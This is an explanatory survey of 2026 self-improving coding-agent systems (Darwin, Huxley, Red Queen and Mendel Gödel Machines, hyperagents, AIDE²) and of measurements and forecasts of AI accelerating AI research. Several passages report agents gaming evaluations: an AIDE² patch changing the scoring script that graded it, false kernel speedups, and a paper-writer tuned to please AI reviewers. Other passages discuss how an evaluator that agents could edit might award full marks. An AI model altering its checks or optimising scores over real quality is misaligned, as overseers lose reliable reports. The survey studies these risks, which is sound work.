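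The clade score had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78 with the best later results. Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant so that the result being predicted wasn't part of the prediction. The comparison still favours the clade score somewhat, because it uses results from other descendants, which don't exist when an agent is new. Agents' own scores, based on a few dozen tests, are also noisy, which would weaken their correlation with later results. An agent with many descendants also has more chances to produce a very good one, so the results depend partly on which agents each system chose to edit.

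Even so, the finding is a problem for greedy selection. It is consistent with the DGM's control run, in which always editing the best agent led to a final score of 39.7% instead of 50%. An agent might score well because of a trick that helps on the benchmark but makes its code harder to change. A weaker agent with a good editing tool could be a better ancestor. The finding also weakens the assumption, central to the DGM, that getting better at coding tasks means getting better at self-modification.

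Wang and colleagues compared the systems directly, giving each the same starting agent and a budget of 800 tests. On 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the HGM's best agent solved 34 (56.7%), the DGM's 32 (53.3%) and SICA's 30 (50%), though Luo and colleagues point out that each figure comes from a single run. SICA also hit repeated errors before it had used half its budget. The HGM had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours against the DGM's 1,231, partly because it tests agents on one problem at a time and can stop testing those that look unpromising.

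A longer run on all 500 problems raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 problems from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the best agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent, so some of the improvement carried over. But Luo and colleagues note that nobody has compared the HGM with a version that uses a frozen improver. Its better results could come from choosing better agents to edit, even if the agents became no better at editing.

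### Better scaffolds or more computation

Several of the DGM's changes make an agent attempt a problem more than once, and its better agents generally cost more to run. The calculation with five attempts shows how much repeated attempts could achieve without any better understanding of the problem. A fairer test would give the starting agent the same extra computation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) calls for this comparison ("harness" is another word for scaffold) and for tests on problems not used in the search.

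The results so far are not encouraging for self-editing scaffolds. According to a summary in *Dalek* (2026), automatic scaffold improvement does not consistently beat spending more computation on each problem, and the gains carry over only weakly to new problems. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) finds that overfitting or extra computation explains much of the gain in many settings. The DGM's gains with other models are evidence against pure overfitting, but they don't rule out extra computation, because extra attempts would help those models too. However, *SelfSearch* (2026) reports experiments in which letting the improver change seemed to help even though no benchmark score guided the search.

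The fixed language model also limits improvement. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that rewriting a scaffold can widen the range of solutions an agent can find, but that progress must level off at the best result any scaffold could get from that model. This is almost true by definition, and nobody knows how high the limit is. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists a later system, Live-SWE-agent, that raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 70.6% to 75.4% by writing tools as it worked. This eliminated about 16% of its remaining failures, compared with 37.5% for the DGM. The smaller reduction is consistent with stronger agents leaving less for a scaffold to fix, though the two systems also work differently.

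Changing the model can matter as much as many rounds of self-editing. Wang and colleagues adapted their starting agent from the DGM's. With GPT-5 mini, it solved 40% of their 60 problems before any self-improvement, while the DGM's starting agent had solved 20% of a similar set with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later score of 78.3% on the same 60 problems with Qwen3.6, a newer open model. Such comparisons can't show whether a higher score comes from a better method of self-improvement or a better model. Robeyns and colleagues and the DGM's designers both suggest letting future systems retrain the model as well as edit the scaffold. This could raise the limit but would make each round much more expensive.

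## Making the improver and its tests editable (2026)

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) let agents rewrite their own code, but not the step that decided what to change or the benchmark that scored the result. In 2026 several groups let one or both of these change during the search.

### Hyperagents

A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can edit any part of the program, including its own prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Zhang and colleagues started with a simple one, whose task agent called a language model once and returned the answer. Its meta agent had a tool for running commands, a tool for editing files, and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. It could also look up earlier results and the number of rounds left.

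This freedom brought no advantage on programming exercises. Hyperagents' median score on the 50 Polyglot exercises rose from 14% to 34% over 80 rounds, slightly less than the DGM had achieved with a diagnosis step designed for programming. Hyperagents did better on other tasks, such as predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The DGM's median test score on that task was 0%, because its instructions dealt only with improving a programmer. It reached 59% after Zhang and colleagues rewrote the instructions by hand, while hyperagents reached 71% without this help. The 12-point difference could be due to chance, but hyperagents did at least as well as the DGM with hand-written instructions.

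In the control with a fixed improver, the median score on the same task was 0%. This comparison overstates the value of the editable improver, because the first task agent scored 0% only because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would have scored about 50%, so much of the rise to 71% came from learning to format answers correctly. Still, the fixed improver usually failed to correct even the format in 100 rounds.

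The editable meta agents improved their own records by writing code to log each version's score and keeping notes on what had worked. One note describes a version of the reviewer that accepted 94% of the papers and had an accuracy of 52%, down from 61% earlier. The meta agent concluded that wording such as "critical yet fair" made the reviewer too lenient, and replaced it with explicit reasons for rejection.

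### Moving an improver to a new task

Keeping good records should help with almost any task. To test this, Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from runs on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds. They then picked the best one using a validation set and scored it on separate test problems:

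imp@50 = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

Because the meta agent can't change during the test, this measures how good an improver it already is. Zhang and colleagues also transferred each half of the hyperagent separately:

| Meta agent | Starting task agent | Median imp@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.000 |
| Original | Transferred | 0.100 |
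| Transferred | Original | 0.620 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is better evidence of an improved improver than a rising benchmark score, because the improver had never worked on the task. But the starting agents again scored 0 because their answers were in the wrong format. Guessing randomly among the four possible grades in the right format would have scored about 0.25.

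The advantage also nearly disappeared in a longer test. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. The runs from scratch may have had time to discover the same methods, or both may have been close to the limit for this task, since a grader designed by people scored 0.670. In either case, the transferred improver gave a head start but no lasting increase in the rate of improvement. Some of the head start may have come from extra computation, because Zhang and colleagues limited the number of rounds but let agents call the language model more often within each round.

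### Weco's AIDE²

Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents, announced AIDE² in July 2026. The improver in the main experiment was AIDE-human, an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years and that ran on Claude Opus 4.7. It rewrote a second agent, starting from AIDE₀, a simpler, related agent that ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes how Weco graded each version of its agent on three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, solving optimisation puzzles and improving scaffolds. Each task had a fixed dollar budget, which covered the language model and the cost of running its code. The agent saw one score while it worked, but its grade came from a separate score on hidden data. A rewritten agent replaced the current one only if its grade was higher.

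AIDE-human proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, and seven passed. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for AIDE-human itself. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Weco calls the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next. But the agent proposing the rewrites never changed, so these gains are not evidence that each improvement made the next one easier.

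Many of the changes made better use of the budget. AIDE₀ put the full history of its attempts into every prompt, so its prompts grew as it worked. The final version, AIDE₈₅, used a short summary instead, which made prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and left more money for further attempts. It also divided its attempts among five styles of solution, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, instead of always refining the best one so far. Another change, a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, never affected a choice.

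One patch in AIDE₈₅ affected the evaluator. The scoring script for one task failed on every test case if a single case failed, and the patch prevented this. Weco points out that the system repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the repair may have raised the agent's grade without improving its work, and it means the agent's code could influence how the evaluator graded it.

Weco then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to select them, covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and a physics-based weather model. AIDE₈₅ matched or beat AIDE-human on all four. An earlier version, AIDE₄₇, did better still on the machine-learning competitions and the weather model, so the last two rewrites did not help everywhere. The weather result is the most striking because none of the selection tasks resembled it, though that benchmark had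 only one task. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ both found nearly the same improvement in all three attempts, while AIDE₀ and AIDE-human each found a comparable one at most once.

Weco also checked for false speedups. A kernel can run faster in an isolated timing test without speeding up the program that uses it, and *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes this gap as a central failure of systems that repeatedly optimise code. Each agent optimised kernels using an isolated test. Weco then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks, which gave 38 combinations of kernel and program. The share of false speedups fell from 55% for AIDE₀ (21 of 38) to 32% for AIDE₈₅ (12 of 38), although Weco had not selected for a lower rate. The share for AIDE-human was 39% (15 of 38), and its difference from AIDE₈₅ could be chance. A false speedup in a third of cases would still be a serious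 problem if nobody checked the results before building on them.

### Weco's test for ignition

Weco distinguishes several levels of recursion. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), the company says it has reached the first, "net positive", but not the second, "ignition", which requires an improved agent to be better at running the loop than the agent that produced it.

To test for ignition, Weco used AIDE₄₇ as the improver. In three runs AIDE₄₇ proposed rewrites of a copy of itself, and in three others AIDE-human proposed rewrites of the same starting agent. Each run lasted 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for AIDE-human. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for AIDE-human, which might mean it improved the agent faster. Weco considers the result inconclusive, because the runs varied a lot and more of them would have cost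 too much.

The comparison shows that an agent produced by five automatic rewrites can do the improver's job about as well as one that people had spent two years developing. AIDE₀ might already have been nearly as good, and running it as the improver too would show how much the rewrites contributed.

### Evaluators that change with the agents

Hyperagents and AIDE² both relied on fixed tests, which stop being useful once agents do well enough. If every agent passes all 50 problems in a benchmark, you can't tell from their scores which is best. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can measure. Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test.

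Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let AI evaluators improve alongside the agents they judge. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. Every program in the system's archive contains task agents, evaluators and a meta agent, all of them editable. The search is divided into periods called epochs:

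1. The system freezes one evaluator, which judges the task agents until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the meta agents produce new evaluators. The system scores these on an anchor, a fixed set of cases for which the right answer is known.
3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator that does best on the anchor takes over. If none beats the present one, it stays.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from two different judges are not comparable.

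The anchor is a set of real conference decisions for paper reviewers and a set of human grades for proof graders. It only has to show whether an evaluator can tell good work from bad, so it doesn't need to contain good papers or proofs by the agents themselves.

An evaluator could do well on a few cases by luck, so the system compares evaluators by a cautious estimate, the value that the true success rate is 95% likely to exceed given the results so far. An evaluator that is right in 9 of 10 cases gets about 0.64. One that is right in 40 of 50 gets about 0.69, so it ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

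Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a bad replacement can cost. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the anchor, and suppose every estimate is within η of the truth. The new evaluator has the higher estimate, so:

Q(new) ≥ estimate(new) − η ≥ estimate(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

If the old evaluator's true score is 0.80 and η is 0.02, the new evaluator's true score must be at least 0.76. The guarantee applies only to the anchor, so an evaluator might still misjudge work unlike anything in it.

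### What changing the evaluator achieved

The comparison system, HGM-H, combines hyperagents with the Huxley–Gödel Machine's method of choosing which agent to edit, and keeps its evaluators fixed. Iacob and colleagues ran both systems with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark that already has tests. The Red Queen system also developed an AI code reviewer as a second source of scores. At low reasoning effort, the Red Queen system's best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for HGM-H's best and 68.8% for the model in a simple scaffold. The two searches were about level after using the same number of tokens (the units of text a model processes). The Red Queen system moved ahead later, when HGM-H stopped finding better agents. On Polyglot, its lead was smaller, at 71.7% to 69.9%, though it used fewer tokens.

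The system can change the tasks instead of the judge. In one experiment, agents designed rewards for a simulated four-legged robot that was learning to walk, and a growing obstacle appeared in its path from the second epoch. The final test was to make the robot jump, which all five searches with the obstacle achieved, compared with three of five without it. However, people designed this sequence of tasks.

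Paper writing is a more revealing case because no fixed test was available. For the same number of tokens, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers by the Red Queen system's writer and 21.8% of those by HGM-H's. Without the one reviewer that came from the Red Queen system, the figures are 42% and 26%. The Red Queen writer had become better at satisfying AI reviewers, but it is unclear whether it wrote better papers, since one reviewer accepted 2% of them, another accepted 81%, and no human reviewers saw any.

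HGM-H's reviewer was also biased towards AI-written papers, which it accepted 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct this, the Red Queen system collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates, and still matched 80% of the real conference decisions. But equal acceptance rates are the right goal only if the AI and human papers are equally good, and nobody had checked whether they were.

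On mathematical proofs, the Red Queen system's best prover averaged 4.33 marks out of 7, compared with 3.73 for HGM-H's and 4.07 for a prover designed by people. These differences could be due to chance. Without the Red Queen system's own grader, its prover did about as well as the human-designed one.

### Getting more from each test, or doing without tests

Testing agents is expensive, so it helps to learn more from each result. The Darwin and Huxley–Gödel Machines show the improver one failed attempt at a time. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley–Gödel Machine's scores and its way of choosing agents, but often shows the improver two attempts from the archive, either by the same agent on two tasks or by two agents on the same task. Comparing them needs no extra test because both are already on record.

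Suppose a task needs six skills and an agent fails because it lacks one of them. An improver that picks a skill at random to fix has a 1 in 6 chance of choosing correctly. If the agent also fails a second task that shares three of those skills, and the same weakness caused both failures, the improver can pick from those three, which raises its chance to 1 in 3. If the failures had different causes, comparing them could lead the improver to the wrong skill. Liu and colleagues prove that comparing failures gives this kind of advantage in a simplified model, assuming the comparisons are sound.

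They then ran the Mendel and Huxley–Gödel Machines from the same starting agents, each with 200 tests, 24 edits and the open model Qwen3.6. On 60 Polyglot exercises, the score rose from 50.8% to 93.2% with Mendel and to 77.9% with Huxley. On 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the gap between the two was only three problems. They also tested the agents developed on Polyglot on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The starting agent scored 16.7%, the Mendel agent 26.7% and the Huxley agent 13.3%.

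These results are promising, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford only a few independent runs. When they kept the comparisons between tasks but removed those between agents, the improver still had more evidence than in the Huxley version, but the Polyglot score was lower, at 74.6%. Either the extra evidence sometimes lowers scores, or scores vary by several points between runs.

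Other researchers leave scores out of the search. Ren and colleagues propose evaluation-free self-improvement for coding agents, and the SelfSearch experiments also had no benchmark score to guide them. With nothing to remove bad edits, such a system improves only if its edits help on average. Suppose 60% of edits raise an agent's ability by one point and 40% lower it by one. After 50 edits, an untested system gains about 10 points. A system that tests every edit perfectly and keeps only the good ones gains 30, but it must run 50 tests. If only 40% of edits help, the untested system loses 10 points while the tested one still gains 20. GPT-3.5's self-edits in the STOP experiments did harm on average. Skipping tests therefore makes most sense when the improver is strong and testing takes a lot of time or compute. Researchers still need a test at the end to find out whether the agent improved.

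### What each system could change

The table covers the main experiments.

| Part | Hyperagents | AIDE² | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold that does the task | Edited | Edited | Edited | Edited |
| Code that proposes changes | Edited | Fixed, except in the ignition test | Edited | Agents edit themselves, using evidence chosen by fixed rules |
| Evaluator that guides the search | Fixed | Fixed, apart from one repair | AI judges change, but the anchor is fixed | Fixed |
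| Rule for choosing which agent to edit | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Final held-out tests | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Budget | Fixed number of rounds | Fixed dollars per task | Fixed amount of search | Fixed number of tests and edits |
| Goal | Set by people | Set by people | Set by people, who also decide how it can change | Set by people |

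### Whether something has to stay fixed

Suppose a system could change both an agent and its evaluator, and kept any change that raised the agent's score. An evaluator that gave every agent full marks would then produce the highest possible score, however bad the agent was. Something similar happened on a small scale in EURISKO, where one heuristic got itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries. The anchor in the Red Queen system prevents this, because an evaluator that approves everything does badly on cases that people rejected.

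But an anchor based on human judgement can also limit how good evaluators become. If a conference makes the right decision about 80% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with about 80% of its decisions. A worse reviewer that had learned the committee's biases might agree with 85%, and so score higher. Iacob and colleagues recognise that benchmarks may impose such a limit, and hope that extra objectives, such as rejecting AI-written papers that fooled an earlier reviewer, will help evaluators get past it. People chose that objective too, so it adds to the outside measure instead of removing it.

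Some outside measures don't depend on human judgement in each case. A clock can time a program, a proof checker can verify a proof, and the next day's weather can test a forecast. These measures can still distinguish good systems from better ones after both have surpassed people. But people have to decide what to measure, and Weco's false speedups show how easily a precise measurement can fail to serve its purpose.

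Zhang and colleagues expect the editable part of the system to keep growing to include the evaluation, then the computing environment and eventually the hardware. The model could also become editable. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note that AI systems already train on data they generate themselves. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, Schlak (2026) reports the opposing concern that an AI unable to judge its own results may stall after the first loop.

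Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing which agent to edit next. The rule began as random choice, and in every run the hyperagents replaced it with a version of a standard formula that favours agents with high scores and few descendants. The average test score over paper review and robotics was 0.491 with the hyperagents' rules, 0.428 with random choice and 0.532 with the rule that people had written. The differences could be due to chance, but there was no sign that letting hyperagents edit the rule worked better than having people design it well.

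A measure that is fixed in one experiment can itself be tested in a later one. For example, researchers can use a benchmark to compare two agents, then run another experiment to check whether the benchmark was a good guide. Each change still has to be judged by something outside it, and this usually takes longer the further the change is from the code being optimised. Timing a kernel is quick, but finding out whether it speeds up training means running the training program. Weco used six runs of 50 steps to test whether AIDE₄₇ was a better improver than AIDE-human, and the result was still unclear. Even if more of the system can keep being made editable, the time these tests take may determine how quickly that happens.

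## Effects on the pace of AI development: measurements and forecasts (2025 to 2026)

Hyperagents and AIDE² rewrite the code around a language model that stays the same. The companies that train the models run a larger and slower loop, in which engineers use one model to help write the software that trains the next. A better coding tool could speed up this loop by writing code faster, finding ways to train a model with less computation, or suggesting better ideas. Most published figures are about writing code.

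### Anthropic's figures from June 2026

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

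Anthropic says the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The company also polled 130 research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR took 246 tasks from 16 experienced programmers and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the trial is a better guide to the reliability of such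 estimates than to the current effect of AI. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

Companies can count how much code they produce, and in an analysis published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tried to work out what an eightfold increase implies. He gives two possible explanations. Coding may have become at least 23 times faster while extra code is worth little, so researchers spend most of the time they save on other work. Alternatively, coding may have sped up less, while extra code is worth a lot. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have plausibly more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done.

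A simple case shows how eight can turn into two. Suppose an engineer spends a third of the day on code and the rest on other work, both before and after AI arrives, and that:

output = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3)

If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3), which is 2.

A company may still gain less than its individual engineers do. Anthropic reports that reviewing code has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it. An automated reviewer helps and would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Staff also have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

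### Efficiency and ideas

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup in real training. AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time suggests that code engineers have already tuned has much less room for improvement.

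The evidence about models' research ideas is more limited. Anthropic picked 129 moments in research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A copy of Claude that knew how the session had ended judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. However, these moments were selected because the researcher had chosen badly. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

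In another experiment, Claude agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. For about $18,000, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

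*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, which says that the share of research computing spent on running models for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have been 1% or less at the start. The increase suggests that OpenAI's researchers find the agents worth the computing power they use, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI also says it is making "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. Google DeepMind's 1% figure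 for AlphaEvolve measures efficiency, not the pace of research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the combined effect on how fast models improve. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

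The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR weighed this with other evidence and estimated that the current pace of progress on well-specified tasks was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the pace were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

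METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. A 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, the whole process becomes twice as fast if AI makes 55% of it 12 times as fast and leaves the rest, such as waiting for experiments, unchanged.

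Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's caveats that the estimate relies on an index of tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and is 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

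A change in training methods could also explain part of the acceleration. The research organisation Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Both training methods and tools changed between the two periods METR compared. A better test would have some of Anthropic's researchers use last year's models for a while, similar to Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which Intel's engineers had to work with old computers.

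The acceleration is also hard for outsiders to see. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and then a return to the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't examine the unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that revealing what drives the speedup would give other developers a road map.

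METR used its access to correct Anthropic's account. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

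If AI doubled the speed of research once and then stopped improving as a researcher, progress would continue at the new speed without accelerating further. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible.

### The growth model and r

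The simplest forecasts of a software-driven acceleration suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easier discoveries usually come first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. The returns parameter, r, shows which effect wins. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles:

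efficiency = (total research so far)^r

Suppose researchers have done 100 units of work so far. If r is 1, doubling efficiency takes another 100 units, and doubling it again takes 200. The second doubling needs twice as much work, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes the same time.

| r | Work for the first doubling | Work for the second | Time for the second, compared with the first |
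|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 units | 59 units | 0.71 times as long |
| 1 | 100 units | 200 units | the same |
| 0.5 | 300 units | 1,200 units | twice as long |

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year and r is 2, the next takes 8.5 months, then 6, then about 4. Even infinitely many doublings would take less than three and a half years in total, so the model must break down before then. If r is 0.5, the doublings take one year, then two, then four. Doublings speed up when r is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1, which was also the threshold for k in the self-compiling compiler example.

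Cunningham and colleagues estimate r from past growth. When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to about a third each year. Staff numbers and the supply of chips have each grown about threefold a year, so:

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This falls exactly on the dividing line, but the inputs are uncertain. The paper also cites one estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, and another that it improves only 1.5-fold a year for small models. With the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 under the first estimate and 0.4 under the second.

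Cunningham and colleagues cite historical studies, including a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, which found that software progress does not keep accelerating if the only feedback is that past discoveries help with new ones. Any acceleration would have to come from AI contributing to the research, so the loop works only if efficiency gains increase the amount of research AI can do.

### How close AI companies are to the threshold

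AI does only part of the research, so r alone isn't enough to tell whether progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add two quantities. The first is how much a gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch index, which they find is about 4.5 points per doubling. The second is how much each extra point increases the company's research effort. If r is 1, acceleration sustains itself when doubling efficiency at least doubles research effort. Spread over 4.5 points, that is about 15% more research effort per point.

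They then check this against recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower still, because people tend to overestimate the benefit and their labour is only one part of research.

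However, the result is sensitive to r. If r were 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. If r were 0.4, the threshold would be nearly 40%. The benefit of each point also seems to be growing. If the October polls were accurate and productivity had doubled in a few months, each point would be worth more than 15% as long as the newer model scored less than five points higher. The polls are too weak to establish this, but they show how quickly the answer could change. METR (2026) says in a summary of the paper that its two METR authors can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

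### Whether experiments need more chips than code can save

Researchers have to test new training methods on real models, which takes chips as well as code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments. If AI supplies ever more researchers but the number of chips stays fixed, the researchers may have to wait for results.

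How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace some of the experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They used a standard formula from economics. If labour, L, and computing for experiments, E, have equal weight, it is:

research effort = (½L^p + ½E^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

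The elasticity of substitution, σ, is high if one input can easily replace the other. The table shows what happens when labour grows but the computing stays the same. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × E.)

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

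If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double research effort, so a software-driven acceleration would soon fade, but it could go much further if σ is 2. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive.

Training may need more chips too. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. In their extreme example, capability equals training computation multiplied by either itself or the efficiency of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of computation, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 20 adds nothing. One reply is that researchers developed algorithms for large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for methods that make better use of the chips they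 had.

More efficient training also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps less if researchers have to test each new idea on a larger model than the last. Companies can also spend revenue from better models on chips, though the acceleration would then depend on factories and power stations as well as software.

AI could also speed up only the easy parts of training, and by Amdahl's law the rest would limit the total gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts that end unless AI also improves whatever is holding progress back. A shortage of good training data could have the same effect.

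METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR's view changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic expects that if AI systems built their successors, the pace of development would depend on the supply of computing and the discovery of more efficient methods.

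### Forecasts

In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (forecasters with a record of accurate predictions) whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. Scores on the Epoch index rise by a roughly constant amount for each doubling of effective compute, so a 1.9-fold increase in the rate at which Anthropic's scores rise is already a large part of the way to a tripling. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

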